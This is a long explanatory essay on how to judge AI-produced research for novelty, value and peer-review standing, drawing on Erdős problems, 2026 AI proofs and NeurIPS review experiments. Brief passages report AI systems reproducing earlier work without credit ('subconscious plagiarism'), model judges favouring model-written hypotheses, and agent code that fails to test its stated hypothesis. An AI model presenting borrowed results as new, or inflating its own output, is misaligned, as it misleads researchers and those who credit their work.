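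Feng and colleagues read Aletheia's logs and found no sign that it had taken any of the four rediscovered solutions directly from the earlier source, but the logs don't record what the model absorbed in training. For problem 935, copying from van Doorn is very unlikely, because he posted his comment after the model's training data ended. The answer to problem 1089 is in a remark in a 1981 paper by Bannai and Bannai. Aletheia never mentions that paper in its log but refers many times to the 1983 sequel. Feng and colleagues consider this a very likely case of what they call "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training without credit.

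The four results that survived are modest. Problem 654 is whether, among *n* points with no four on a circle, one must have nearly *n* different distances to the others. Aletheia showed that the answer is no by putting half of the points on a horizontal line and half on a vertical one, in mirror-image pairs on either side of the crossing. Any point on the vertical line is equally far from both members of each horizontal pair, and vice versa, so no point has more than about 3*n*/4 different distances to the others. The points' distances from the crossing are powers of 2 on one line and powers of 3 on the other, which ensures that no four points lie on a circle. Aletheia's attempt at a harder version, in which no three points may lie on a line, was wrong.

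The difference between new and old results is small here. Problem 652 counts as new, although Feng and colleagues describe its solution as an immediate reduction to published results, while Problem 333 counts as old because it follows immediately from a published theorem. The distinction is defensible, since the solution to 652 needs about a page of argument around the known theorem, but another team might have classified the problems differently.

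In their companion paper, Feng and colleagues rate 652, 654 and 1040 as "negligible novelty" and 1051 as "minor novelty". The top rating on their scale is "landmark breakthrough", so the scale mixes novelty with value.

### How much a failed search should count

Feng and colleagues call their count of four novel solutions an upper bound. The count was once nine, and it fell because people kept tracing solutions to earlier work, not because they found mathematical errors. The slowest step was deciding whether the solutions were already in the literature and whether they answered the intended question. Formal verification would not have helped, since Lean checks whether a proof is correct, not whether it is new. Feng and colleagues find it plausible that people also discovered the remaining four solutions years ago, perhaps as special cases of something more general, and never thought them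 worth publishing.

A failed search is still evidence. Let *p* be the probability, before anyone searches, that an earlier solution exists, and let *s* be the probability that the search would find it if it does. If the search finds nothing, the probability that an earlier solution exists falls to

*p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*).

Nine of Aletheia's 13 answers were already known, so *p* = 0.7 is a reasonable starting estimate of the probability that a solution of this kind is old. If a search finds 80% of earlier solutions, a result still has a 32% chance of being old after one search finds nothing. A second search lowers that chance a lot if it is independent of the first, but much less if both searches miss the same kinds of paper.

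An earlier solution to a famous conjecture is less likely to be missed, because it would have been news. If *p* is 0.01, the same failed search leaves only a 0.2% chance that the conjecture had already been solved. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that in 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The conjecture was nearly 80 years old and well known, so an earlier disproof is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The novelty of AI results is most doubtful for easy problems that few people have thought about, which are the kind Aletheia mostly solved.

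### The public register

Many people tried AI systems on Bloom's list after October 2025, and it became hard to track who had found what, so the mathematician Terence Tao started a public register of AI contributions to the Erdős problems. It separates solutions that an AI system produced by itself from those produced with people. It has other categories for searches that found existing solutions and for machine-checked versions of known proofs. The register is also updated when someone finds earlier work behind an apparently new solution, so its counts of new results can fall.

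Counts of problems solved with AI in early 2026 depend heavily on which results are included. Feng and colleagues listed eight full solutions and two partial ones that AI systems of any kind had produced autonomously and that still seemed new. Several of the eight, including the one to problem 728, closely follow earlier human arguments. Scientific American, citing Tao's register, reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems to "solved" since October, mostly through literature searches. A headline that 100 open problems had been solved with AI would have matched the website's labels, but it would have been quite misleading about how much of the mathematics was new.

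AI systems have solved much harder problems since then, but the newer totals have not been checked as closely. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) used a language model to read 32,944 mathematics preprints posted between March and August 2026. In 1,712 of them, the authors disclosed that AI had made a substantive contribution. These papers yielded 717 records of named open problems, and the model labelled 510 of them (71%) as fully resolved. It relied on the authors' descriptions, so the 510 include any rediscoveries that the authors failed to notice. Aletheia's rate of nine out of 13 can't be used to estimate how many there are, because these authors chose their own problems and many presumably know the literature well.

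### Whether AI ideas are new

An idea for a study is harder to compare with earlier work than a theorem is, so researchers usually ask experts how novel it seems. In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto did this with more than 100 specialists in language technology. Without knowing who had written each idea, the reviewers rated a language model's ideas as more novel than those of human experts. This shows that the ideas were new to the reviewers.

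In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for earlier work that resembled 50 AI-written research documents. The experts found that 24% of the documents either paraphrased an existing method step for step or borrowed heavily from existing work. The researchers who wrote the earlier papers confirmed these cases. Since a search can miss a source, the true share may be higher. A referee is much more likely to catch such cases by searching for the original work than by only asking whether an idea seems familiar.

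In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang then had 43 researchers carry out the ideas. Each researcher was randomly assigned an idea from a human expert or a language model, spent over 100 hours on it and wrote a short paper. Reviewers scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. Compared with the ratings of the bare ideas, scores fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ones on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality, and the model's earlier lead disappeared. The larger drop in novelty is more likely to come from vague proposals than from other people publishing in the meantime, which affected the human ideas too. A vague proposal can sound original until reviewers see exactly what someone did and recognize a familiar method.

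Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, asked scientists to judge hypotheses that language models had generated from the puzzles in the scientists' own preprints. These scientists should know the relevant literature unusually well. The team invited the scientists behind 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and 6,749 took part, about one for every 18 preprints. They gave 25,139 sets of ratings, covering novelty, feasibility, the probability that the hypothesis was true and their willingness to pursue it. Those who took part may differ from those who didn't.

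Bao and colleagues found that human authors suggested far more often than any model that an expected effect might be absent. Models without a separate reasoning stage also tended to propose similar hypotheses, whereas reasoning models were as varied as the human authors. The scientists preferred probable and familiar hypotheses to novel ones, and senior scientists were less willing to pursue any AI hypothesis, however highly they rated it. A low rating for overall appeal is therefore poor evidence that an idea was already known, and may even be a sign that it is new.

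The third pattern is that widely used automatic measures of novelty agreed only weakly with the experts, and language models acting as judges strongly favoured hypotheses from language models. Developers who use another model to judge their system's novelty are therefore likely to overstate it. Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small model on the experts' preferences, and it agreed with the experts more closely than the experts agreed with each other. But it learned from experts who prefer familiar ideas, and it predicts what they will like rather than whether somebody has already done the work.

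*NovBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that current models have a limited understanding of novelty. It compares the models' comments with those of human referees on 1,684 papers from a language technology conference. But the models saw only the novelty claims from each paper's introduction, so the test cannot show whether they would find an earlier paper that disproves those claims.

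### Old results that nobody could find

In October 2025 Sawhney asked ChatGPT about an Erdős problem, and it gave him a reference to a solution. According to Scientific American, he and Sellke then used it to find existing solutions to nine more, along with partial solutions to others. Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on social media that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems. Bloom called this a dramatic misrepresentation, because GPT-5 had found papers that he did not know about. Weil deleted the post.

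None of the ten solutions was new, but finding them was still useful. Researchers who don't know that a problem has been solved may spend months trying to solve it, and they cannot build on the answer. The link between a question and the paper that answers it can also be new. Bannai and Bannai seem not to have realized in 1981 that their remark answered a question of Erdős's, and Bloom's site still listed that question as open in 2025. Someone had to notice the connection, though no further proof was needed.

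Sometimes a connection between two known findings is worth more than either finding alone. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and that others reported unusually viscous blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn cold and white. Hardly anyone had read both sets of papers. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help these people, and a small trial in 1989 found that it did help some patients. His hypothesis was new, even though he reached it entirely by reading published papers.

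For most of the Erdős problems the gain is smaller. Feng and colleagues say the problems that Aletheia resolved had stayed open because they were obscure, not because they were difficult, and few people may have needed an answer that nobody had looked for in 40 years. When an AI system finds a solution in an old paper, an accurate report credits the paper with the solution and the system with the search.

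## Value: whether the result matters

A result can be correct and new and still matter to almost nobody. Even Aletheia's new answers to Erdős problems probably matter to few people. To judge a result's value, we need some idea of whom it could matter to and what they want, and scientists and philosophers disagree about both.

### Four accounts of value

*The Republic of Science*, by the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962), lists three criteria by which scientists judge each other's work. First, a contribution must be plausible given what scientists already believe. Second, they judge its scientific value, which depends on its accuracy, its systematic importance (how much of the rest of science it bears on) and the intrinsic interest of its subject. Third, they judge its originality by how much it should surprise other scientists. Polanyi's example of a discovery that showed the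 highest daring and ingenuity but had no great systematic importance is Neptune, which astronomers found in 1846 by calculating where an unseen planet must be.

Plausibility and originality are conflicting standards. In 1947 Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished physicist, published simple experiments in which hydrogen atoms seemed to pass up to 100 electronvolts to a metal wire, over seven times the energy that binds a hydrogen atom together. The physicists whom Polanyi asked could find no fault in the experiments, but they didn't believe the results or bother to repeat the experiments. Polanyi thinks they missed nothing by ignoring them. He accepts that dismissing implausible results sometimes suppresses good work for a while, but considers this unavoidable if cranks are to be kept out.

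In "Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice" (1977), the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn named five qualities that scientists look for in a theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. A fruitful theory reveals new phenomena, or unnoticed relations between known ones, as Bohr's atom did when it led Urey to deuterium. Kuhn thought fruitfulness deserved more emphasis than it had received, because scientists who choose a theory are also choosing what to work on for years. He denied that the five qualities add up to a procedure, because two scientists who care about all of them can still choose differently if they weigh them differently or disagree about which theory is simpler. His list is meant for choosing between theories, and only fruitfulness is much help in judging a single theorem or measurement.

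In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), Philip Kitcher starts from the fact that there are endlessly many truths, most of which nobody wants to know. He compares science to map-making. A map of the London Underground and a geological map of the same ground can both be accurate, and neither is closer to an ideal map, because people draw maps for different purposes. In Kitcher's view, a scientific question is significant because of human interests, including curiosity, or because its answer would help with another significant question. A dull measurement can therefore be significant through a long chain of questions that ends in one people care about.

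The mathematician William Thurston, writing only about his own subject, argues in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians produce human understanding, and that theorems are only part of how they do it. He notes that people new to computers may print out the first 10,000 primes and then find that they did not really want them. He explains the controversy over Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem in the same way. They used a massive computer calculation to prove that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Thurston thinks the controversy arose because mathematicians wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about the proof. For him, understanding includes having several ways to think about one thing. A derivative, for instance, is the slope of a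 tangent, a speed at an instant, and what one sees when looking at a curve through ever stronger microscopes.

*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote this essay often forget that Thurston wrote it to defend himself. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had used his work as an example of mathematics in which claims came before proofs. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* (1994), Jaffe and Quinn answered that understanding comes on many levels. They thought informal channels might satisfy a mathematician of Thurston's extraordinary ability, but that he should be careful about assuming they would meet the needs of others.

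Polanyi and Kitcher disagree about who should judge. Polanyi leaves the choice of problems to scientists and calls the aim of steering research towards public benefit impossible and "nonsensical". Kitcher thinks research should ideally answer the questions citizens would choose after learning the facts and listening to each other. His account also conflicts with Thurston's. If a computer produced a proof that nobody could follow, and engineers used the theorem to build better aerials, Kitcher would have to call the result significant, because people want better aerials. By Thurston's standard, the result would have achieved very little as mathematics.

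### Whether value is only taste

Whether a result is "interesting" or "surprising" is partly a matter of taste, but not entirely, because a person can be mistaken in calling an AI-written paper worthless or a landmark. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) describes mathematicians' differing views about basic values in a subject that is both humanistic and scientific. Moradifam (2026), in *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*, writes that taste, experience and the culture of a field shape what mathematicians regard as interesting or deep.

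But people do make mistakes about value. The journals that rejected Akerlof's paper on used cars as trivial in effect predicted that economists would learn little from it, and they were wrong. Whether a result is fruitful depends on what happens later, so the judgement can be tested, though sometimes very slowly. Kitcher's account suggests another reply. People may have different interests, but whether a result serves a given interest is a question of fact. Someone who does not care about malaria can still work out which of two studies would be more useful to the doctors who treat it.

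Polanyi explains how scientists come to share standards. Each scientist can judge the fields next to their own, and these neighbourhoods overlap, so a chain of competent judges runs from astronomy to medicine. This is a weaker reply to the objection, since a fashion could spread along the same chain. Thurston admits that mathematicians follow fads, partly because most of them do not like to be lonely.

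The objection holds for what Polanyi calls intrinsic interest. If one person finds prime numbers fascinating and another does not, neither is wrong. But most disputes about whether a result matters are also about who will use it and for what, which can be investigated.

### The value of information

When a result bears on a specific decision, one can calculate its value of information, which is how much the decision's expected payoff rises if the person deciding sees the result first.

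Suppose a lab must choose between methods A and B, where the better method is worth 100 and the other is worth nothing. The lab has no idea which is better, so the expected value of its choice is 50. If it follows a study that has an 80% chance of identifying the better method, the expected value rises to 80, so the study is worth 30.

Now suppose the lab was already 95% sure of A. Without the study it would choose A and expect 95. If the study favours A, nothing changes. If the study favours B, the lab should become less confident, but the probability that A is better is still

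0.95 × 0.2 / (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8) ≈ 83%,

so it should choose A anyway. The study changes no decision and is worth nothing to this lab, although it is exactly as correct and as new as before. In general, if the lab's confidence in its favourite method is *p* and the study is right with probability *r*, the study is worth 100 × (*r* − *p*) when *r* is greater than *p*, and otherwise nothing. A study that was right 99% of the time would be worth 4 to the confident lab.

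Careless studies lower the value of careful ones when readers cannot tell them apart. A lab that is 70% sure of A would gain 10 by following a careful study that is right 80% of the time. But if the lab cannot tell whether an AI-written study is careful, and assumes that such studies are right only 60% of the time, it will ignore the study and gain nothing.

The values of separate studies also do not simply add up. After one study, the undecided lab is 80% sure of the method that the study favoured. A second, independent study of the same quality is worth nothing alone. If it agrees, the lab keeps its choice, and if it disagrees, the evidence is balanced and the lab has no reason to switch. But two further studies together would raise the expected payoff from 80 to 89.6, because the lab could go with the majority of the three. Cheap AI research could be valuable here, since human researchers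 seldom want to repeat a study twice.

These figures are for one lab. If 200 undecided labs face the same choice, one published study is worth 6,000 to them in total.

### Understanding and unforeseen uses

The calculation covers only decisions that somebody can describe in advance. The discovery that the universe is expanding changed people's understanding but hardly any of their decisions. One could assign a payoff to understanding itself, but the calculation would then just return that payoff.

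Uses that nobody foresaw are also missing. In January 1945 a questioner on a BBC programme asked Polanyi and the philosopher Bertrand Russell what technical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of any, though Einstein had published the theory forty years earlier. Within months the first atomic bomb exploded, releasing energy at the expense of mass in accordance with *E* = *mc*². Polanyi adds that Einstein could not have foreseen this, because a dozen or more major discoveries had to come first.

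Satellite navigation is a better example of relativity's practical value than the atomic bomb, because physicists discovered fission by experiment and *E* = *mc*² applies just as much to burning coal. Relativity makes the clocks on GPS satellites gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks on the ground, and without a correction the calculated positions would drift by roughly 10 kilometres a day. Nobody estimating relativity's value in 1945 could have included satellite navigation.

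Polanyi concludes that scientists should be left to pursue their own problems. A safer, more modest conclusion is that systematic importance is a reasonable but rough guide to usefulness that nobody can yet specify. Most results without a known use will probably never have one, but a result that bears on much else has a better chance.

### A correct paper that did not matter

In October 2025 the organizers of Agents4Science, an online conference, required every paper to list an AI system as its lead author. They received 315 manuscripts and accepted 48. Risa Wechsler, a computational astrophysicist at Stanford who reviewed some of the submissions, said in a panel discussion that one of them "may have been technically correct but was neither interesting nor important". She was not convinced that current agents could design questions that advance a field. She said that human scientists learn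 good scientific taste from their teachers, and that she did not know how anyone would teach it to AI.

This is one expert's opinion of one paper, and people write plenty of papers that fit the same description. Models have also improved a great deal since. Still, the failure is easy to explain, because an agent can test whether a method works by running its code but has no comparable test of whether anyone needs the answer. And when a study costs only a few dollars, the people running the agent have little reason to ask first who would care.

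### Answers that people already wanted

The best-known AI proofs of 2026 avoided this problem because people had chosen the questions, often decades earlier. In 1991 Christopher Sogge proposed the local smoothing conjecture, about how sharply waves can focus. Waves can focus very strongly, but according to the conjecture they can do so only briefly. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, reports that Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the conjecture in every dimension, using a newly constructed auxiliary differential equation as the key step.

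Mathematicians already knew that the conjecture implies Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space is needed to turn an infinitely thin needle. Wang and Joshua Zahl had proved the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions only the year before. Much of the proof's systematic importance, in Polanyi's sense, was therefore documented before the proof existed, so nobody had to rely on OpenAI's opinion of it.

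On the same day, OpenAI published a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a conjectured limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain type of logic problem. Hundreds of papers had used the hypothesis to deduce that other tasks, in fields from databases to computational biology, must be slow too. Those conclusions may still be true, but the hypothesis can no longer support them.

OpenAI also announced a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies particle physics, rests on sound mathematics. The result matters to mathematicians because it is part of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), many physicists have little use for the answer because the theory's predictions already match their data.

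The minimum spanning tree algorithm is an even purer case of an answer that people wanted for its own sake. A minimum spanning tree connects every point in a network using links with the smallest total weight, as when joining a group of towns with the least cable. On 23 November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm that finds one without random choices in linear time, meaning that the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of possible links. They wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas and that they had verified, simplified and clarified them.

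The result has almost no practical benefit. David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan had published a linear-time algorithm that uses random choices in 1995. In 2000 Bernard Chazelle published one without random choices that is slower than linear by a factor of at most 4 for any network that could physically exist. Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran then found an algorithm that they proved was as fast as possible, up to a constant factor, but they could not determine how fast that was. If the new algorithm uses costs only by comparing them, as theirs does, then theirs already ran in linear time when it was published in 2002. The new result mainly contributes to theory, by showing that linear time does not require random choices.

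However, a problem can be on a list of open problems without being important. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 90 that answer one of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, and puts at least three at the level of a Fields Medal, the subject's most famous prize. The other 282 are not on that list. AI systems drew up the list, so it is weaker evidence of what mathematicians want than the long history of the Kakeya conjecture.

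The Association for Human Mathematics, a group formed in September to protect human mathematicians from AI, condemned the release, stating, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) replies by imagining Hardy asking Ramanujan who had asked *him* to prove all those bizarre identities. The reply is fair about value, since a result can matter even if nobody requested it, but it does not answer the complaint that AI companies are taking over other people's work. Aaronson, a computer scientist, knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, but he has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in them could do all sorts of new things, some of them practical.

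### Proofs that few people understand

Mathematicians usually hope to gain more from solving a famous problem than the answer itself. The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. OpenAI announced a solution on 8 September 2026. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, says in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that deeper insight into the equations would probably yield new tools for understanding complicated flows, and perhaps better models of turbulence. But the proof is 166 dense pages long, and James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thinks the proof could help the field after serious rewriting, but doesn't teach people much for now.

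Hindustan Times reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the proof in the paper differs from the one the Lean program checked. Hansen thinks the Lean version solves the problem. But a mathematician who studies the paper to learn why the checked proof works may be studying a different argument.

*Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) explains why this matters more than it used to. Mathematicians want to solve problems, develop theories, understand the world, train students and sustain a community. In the past, progress on one of these aims usually brought progress on the others. Someone who solved a hard problem often had to invent a technique, other people gathered around it, and it ended up in textbooks. Solved problems were therefore a good proxy for the other aims. Tao expects them to become a bad proxy if AI companies pursue them alone, which would be another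 example of Goodhart's law.

Tao then tries to define the goal of mathematical problem-solving, and revises it several times. Solving as many problems as possible would reward false proofs, so someone must also verify the proofs. A verified proof may be one that nobody understands, so someone must explain it clearly. Even a clear explanation can be too smooth. Human authors tend to leave signs of what they found difficult, such as an unusually careful lemma, and these show readers where to slow down. Tao recalls struggling through Jean Bourgain's papers as a frustrated young man and coming to understand how Bourgain thought. Other mathematicians must then absorb the result into their own work, and finally someone must put it into the form that students will learn. He considers this last stage the slowest and most valuable. As a rule of thumb, he thinks authors should not publish a result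 unless they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He considers a proof incomplete if no human can properly explain it, even if a computer has verified it.

Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, put the point more briefly in a guest post on Tao's blog, writing that "every AI-generated proof is born an unsolved exposition problem." Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) quote the line in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* to support their view that a result no human has absorbed is knowledge without a root, easy to check but hard to teach or extend. Sanderson's phrase is more hopeful, since people can solve problems. He wants mathematicians to celebrate explanation more. Bessis complains in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026) that they have traditionally done the opposite, and quotes Hardy's scorn for "the men who explain". If AI systems supply most of the proofs,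 human mathematicians may contribute most by explaining them.

Weinreich (2026), in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, rejects that division of labour, arguing that mathematicians care more about solving problems than about the solutions. His evidence is that they are invited to speak about their latest result, however unimportant, and that they prize hard problems partly because these lead to so much research. In his view, a paper used to show that its author had practised the art and understood something completely. He thinks that writing produces this understanding and that reading a machine's proof is no substitute for writing.

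Weinreich argues against Tao using one of Tao's own efforts. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. The conjecture is that if a map given by polynomials can be reversed near every point, it can be reversed everywhere. Anyone with some algebra can check the counterexample, but it is much harder to see where it came from. Tao published a "digestion" of it and disclosed that AI had generated the thoughts in it. Weinreich compares this to a novice who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and who may win a game but is only relaying moves between them.

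The comparison applies to someone who only forwards an explanation, but it is unfair to someone who comes to understand it, as students do with their teachers' ideas. Weinreich's evidence is also limited to what mathematicians reward in each other. People outside the profession, and mathematicians in other fields, may need a theorem without wanting to prove it.

A theorem can be useful to people who do not understand its proof. Anyone who proved something by assuming the Kakeya conjecture can now drop the assumption, and anyone who relied on the exponential time hypothesis has to re-examine their results. Moradifam notes that mathematicians already use the four-colour theorem and the classification of finite simple groups (the building blocks of finite symmetries) as tools, although nobody is expected to hold either proof in mind. People cannot borrow a new method, however, unless they understand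 it. Practical uses may also depend on understanding. Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, write that in information theory, the mathematics of communication and data compression, engineers often need to know how a code works, which they cannot learn from the theorem alone.

A proof that few people understand gives mathematicians some of what they want, and how much depends on the problem. The disproof of the exponential time hypothesis was useful immediately because so many papers depended on whether the hypothesis was true. The Navier–Stokes proof has been less useful so far because researchers were hoping mainly for new tools.

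The missing understanding may come later. Human proofs can take years to absorb too. When Thurston was explaining his work on three-dimensional spaces, he sent notes to about 1,200 people every couple of months, and readers wrote back that a seminar had spent three weeks on the details of a single section. Those readers could ask Thurston questions. With an AI proof, the person who wrote the prompt often cannot answer questions, but the model sometimes can. In *Even more on AI and math*, a researcher says that reading ChatGPT's solution to one of his own open problems gave him little certain insight. But knowing the right answer gave him the motivation, confidence and general direction to find a proof himself. This took him quite a while, and the AI gave good comments on his attempts.

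People disagree about whether humans need to understand the ideas. Aaronson wants to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, but he accepts that someone might be happy to let AI models understand and apply the results. By Thurston's standard, that would not be success, because he wanted *people* to think more clearly. On Kitcher's account, the answer depends on people's goals. Someone who wants a better aircraft wing can leave the understanding to a machine, but someone who is curious about turbulence needs to understand it themselves. More facts about AI will not settle which of these goals mathematics should serve. *Navigating the AI crisis* (2026) lists ten possible aims of mathematics, from establishing truths to raising people who enjoy solving problems. An AI system that is excellent at establishing truths may contribute nothing to the other aims.

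### More results than people can absorb

Even good results can reduce what other people get out of a field. Early in his career Thurston proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years mathematicians were advising each other to stay away because Thurston was "cleaning it out", and graduate students stopped studying the subject. Thurston was sure that plenty of interesting questions remained. He wrote that even if one person could prove every theorem in a field, the theorems "are wasted if nobody else learns them". He blamed the exodus on his papers, which were hard to learn from, and on his own mistaken belief that people wanted the answers.

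Tao sees something similar happening with AI. In a comment that Willison (2026) reproduces, he writes that people are mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". Even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it first, so researchers have a reason to keep promising ideas to themselves. Chuma and colleagues summarize his further observation that problems solved by AI lead to fewer seminars and collaborations and draw few newcomers, though nobody seems to have counted these. By Weinreich's account, dozens of sequel papers appeared within a week of the Jacobian counterexample, many of them written with AI. An AI result can evidently prompt many papers quickly, but this doesn't mean that a group of people is learning the subject together.

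The calculation for the two labs left out the effort of reading. Suppose the effort of reading a paper and judging whether it is relevant is worth 2 to a lab, and one paper in 20 is worth 30 to it. An average paper is then worth 1.5, less than the effort of reading it, so the lab should read none of them, and it misses the useful one. If someone trustworthy picks out the best quarter, and that quarter includes all the useful papers, an average paper in it is worth 6 and the lab should read it. Tao accordingly wants mathematicians to give more credit for refereeing and explaining, and less for being first.

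Specialists' attention is already scarce. In November 2026 Yupan Liu posted a paper, written with AI assistance, proving that QIP(2) = PSPACE. Roughly, this means that a quantum computer can check the answer to any problem an ordinary computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took, by exchanging only two messages with an all-powerful but untrustworthy partner. Researchers had known for years that three messages are enough. In a blog post of 25 November, Aaronson wrote that the result would have been one of the top results of 2025, but that he had almost forgotten it only days after it appeared.

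Only one man is known to have forgotten the theorem, and he had a busy week. The theorem remained as true and as closely connected to the rest of the subject as before. It may have lost some originality in Polanyi's sense, since experts who see such results every week are harder to surprise. Forgetting matters more by Thurston's standard, because a forgotten theorem doesn't help specialists think until one of them goes back to it.

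## What acceptance by peer review shows

Specialists cannot read everything in their field, so they leave much of the sorting to referees. Developers of research agents have also started using referees' verdicts to test their systems. How much a verdict proves depends partly on what referees check.

*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the form that NeurIPS referees filled in for 2021. They had to summarize each submission, discuss its originality, quality, clarity and significance, and judge whether the authors had dealt with its limitations. They scored it from 1 ("Trivial or wrong") to 10 (a "seminal paper") and rated their own confidence from 1 to 5. Only the description of a 5 mentions checking the mathematics and other details carefully, so a referee who had not done so could still enter a 3, for "fairly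 confident".

NeurIPS guidelines still ask referees to examine a paper's core arguments but don't expect them to verify every line, according to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). This is reasonable for unpaid volunteers, who had three or four papers each in 2021. But it makes acceptance poor evidence that the code does what the text describes, or that anyone ran the experiments.

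Referees can also miss simpler problems. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found invented references in nearly 300 papers published in 2024 and 2025 by three language technology conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. This is a small share, since ACL alone accepted about 3,100 papers in 2025, but a referee could have caught most of these references with a quick search.

### Two committees, the same papers

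NeurIPS has twice measured how much its referees agree. Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired the 2014 programme, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees and reported the experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The 2021 chairs repeated it when the conference was more than five times as large, this time without telling the referees that a second committee existed.

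| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the experiment | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |

The 580 include 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Excluding those, the committees disagreed on 27% of the papers in 2021.

In both years, when one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it about half the time. If the 2021 committees had accepted the same number of papers at random, that figure would have been 77%. Refereeing was therefore clearly better than chance, but an author whose paper was accepted had no strong reason to think a second committee would accept it too.

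Much of the disagreement came from differences of opinion. Cortes and Lawrence split each score from 2014 into a part that all the paper's referees shared, a part for how harsh the referee usually was, and a remainder for the referee's own view of the paper. The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so half of the variation left after correcting for harshness was individual opinion. This is not necessarily a fault, because referees judge significance as well as rigour, and people with different interests can reasonably disagree about significance.

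Other disagreements were about facts. In 2021 one committee sometimes found closely related earlier work, a faulty proof or a flawed method that the other had missed. NeurIPS planned to accept any paper in the experiment that at least one committee wanted, unless the other had found a fatal flaw, and it rejected four papers because of such flaws. But about half of the committee chairs who answered a survey about the split decisions thought the paper was borderline.

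Two committees can also agree and both be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of committees that choose papers by counting the references, which would be perfectly consistent but useless. To check the referees' scores against outside evidence, they collected citation counts seven years after the 2014 conference. Among accepted papers, the scores had no significant correlation with later citations. Among rejected papers that had appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. They conclude that the 2014 reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. The finding about good papers is less secure, because citations are only a proxy for quality and accepted papers cover a narrower range of scores, which makes any correlation harder to detect.

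Beygelzimer and colleagues found that a stricter conference makes less reliable decisions. In 2021, one committee picked 29 of the shared papers for a talk or a "spotlight", the conference's two higher honours, and the other picked 25. Only three papers were on both lists.

### The AI Scientist at an ICLR workshop

Lu and colleagues submitted three papers generated by their system, the AI Scientist, for peer review at an ICLR 2025 workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which looks for interesting negative results in deep learning. The workshop's organizers and the conference's leaders had agreed to this in advance. The workshop reviewed 43 papers in all, and the referees knew that some came from an AI system, but not which ones.

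According to the supplement by Lu and colleagues, the system generated 161 ideas, from which the team chose three. The system then produced 30 experimental attempts and 37 write-ups across those three ideas, and the team selected one of each per idea. The paper that passed peer review was one of 24 write-ups of the same idea.

The team kept ideas that suited the workshop and seemed feasible for the system. They dropped experiments if the code had errors or did not faithfully test the hypothesis, and write-ups if they had broken citations, missing figures or too many pages. They did not edit the text. Unlike counting pages, deciding whether code tests a hypothesis takes scientific judgement. Code that failed to test the hypothesis was common in the agents' papers that Meng and colleagues audited.

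One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, where 6 meant marginally above the acceptance threshold and 7 meant a good paper. Sakana AI, which employs several of the system's builders, reports that the paper scored higher than 55% of the human papers. The other two papers fell short. The team had decided beforehand to withdraw all three whatever the verdict, because they did not want to set a precedent before scientists had agreed on rules for such work. The workshop therefore never formally accepted the paper, though the organizers said they very likely would have.

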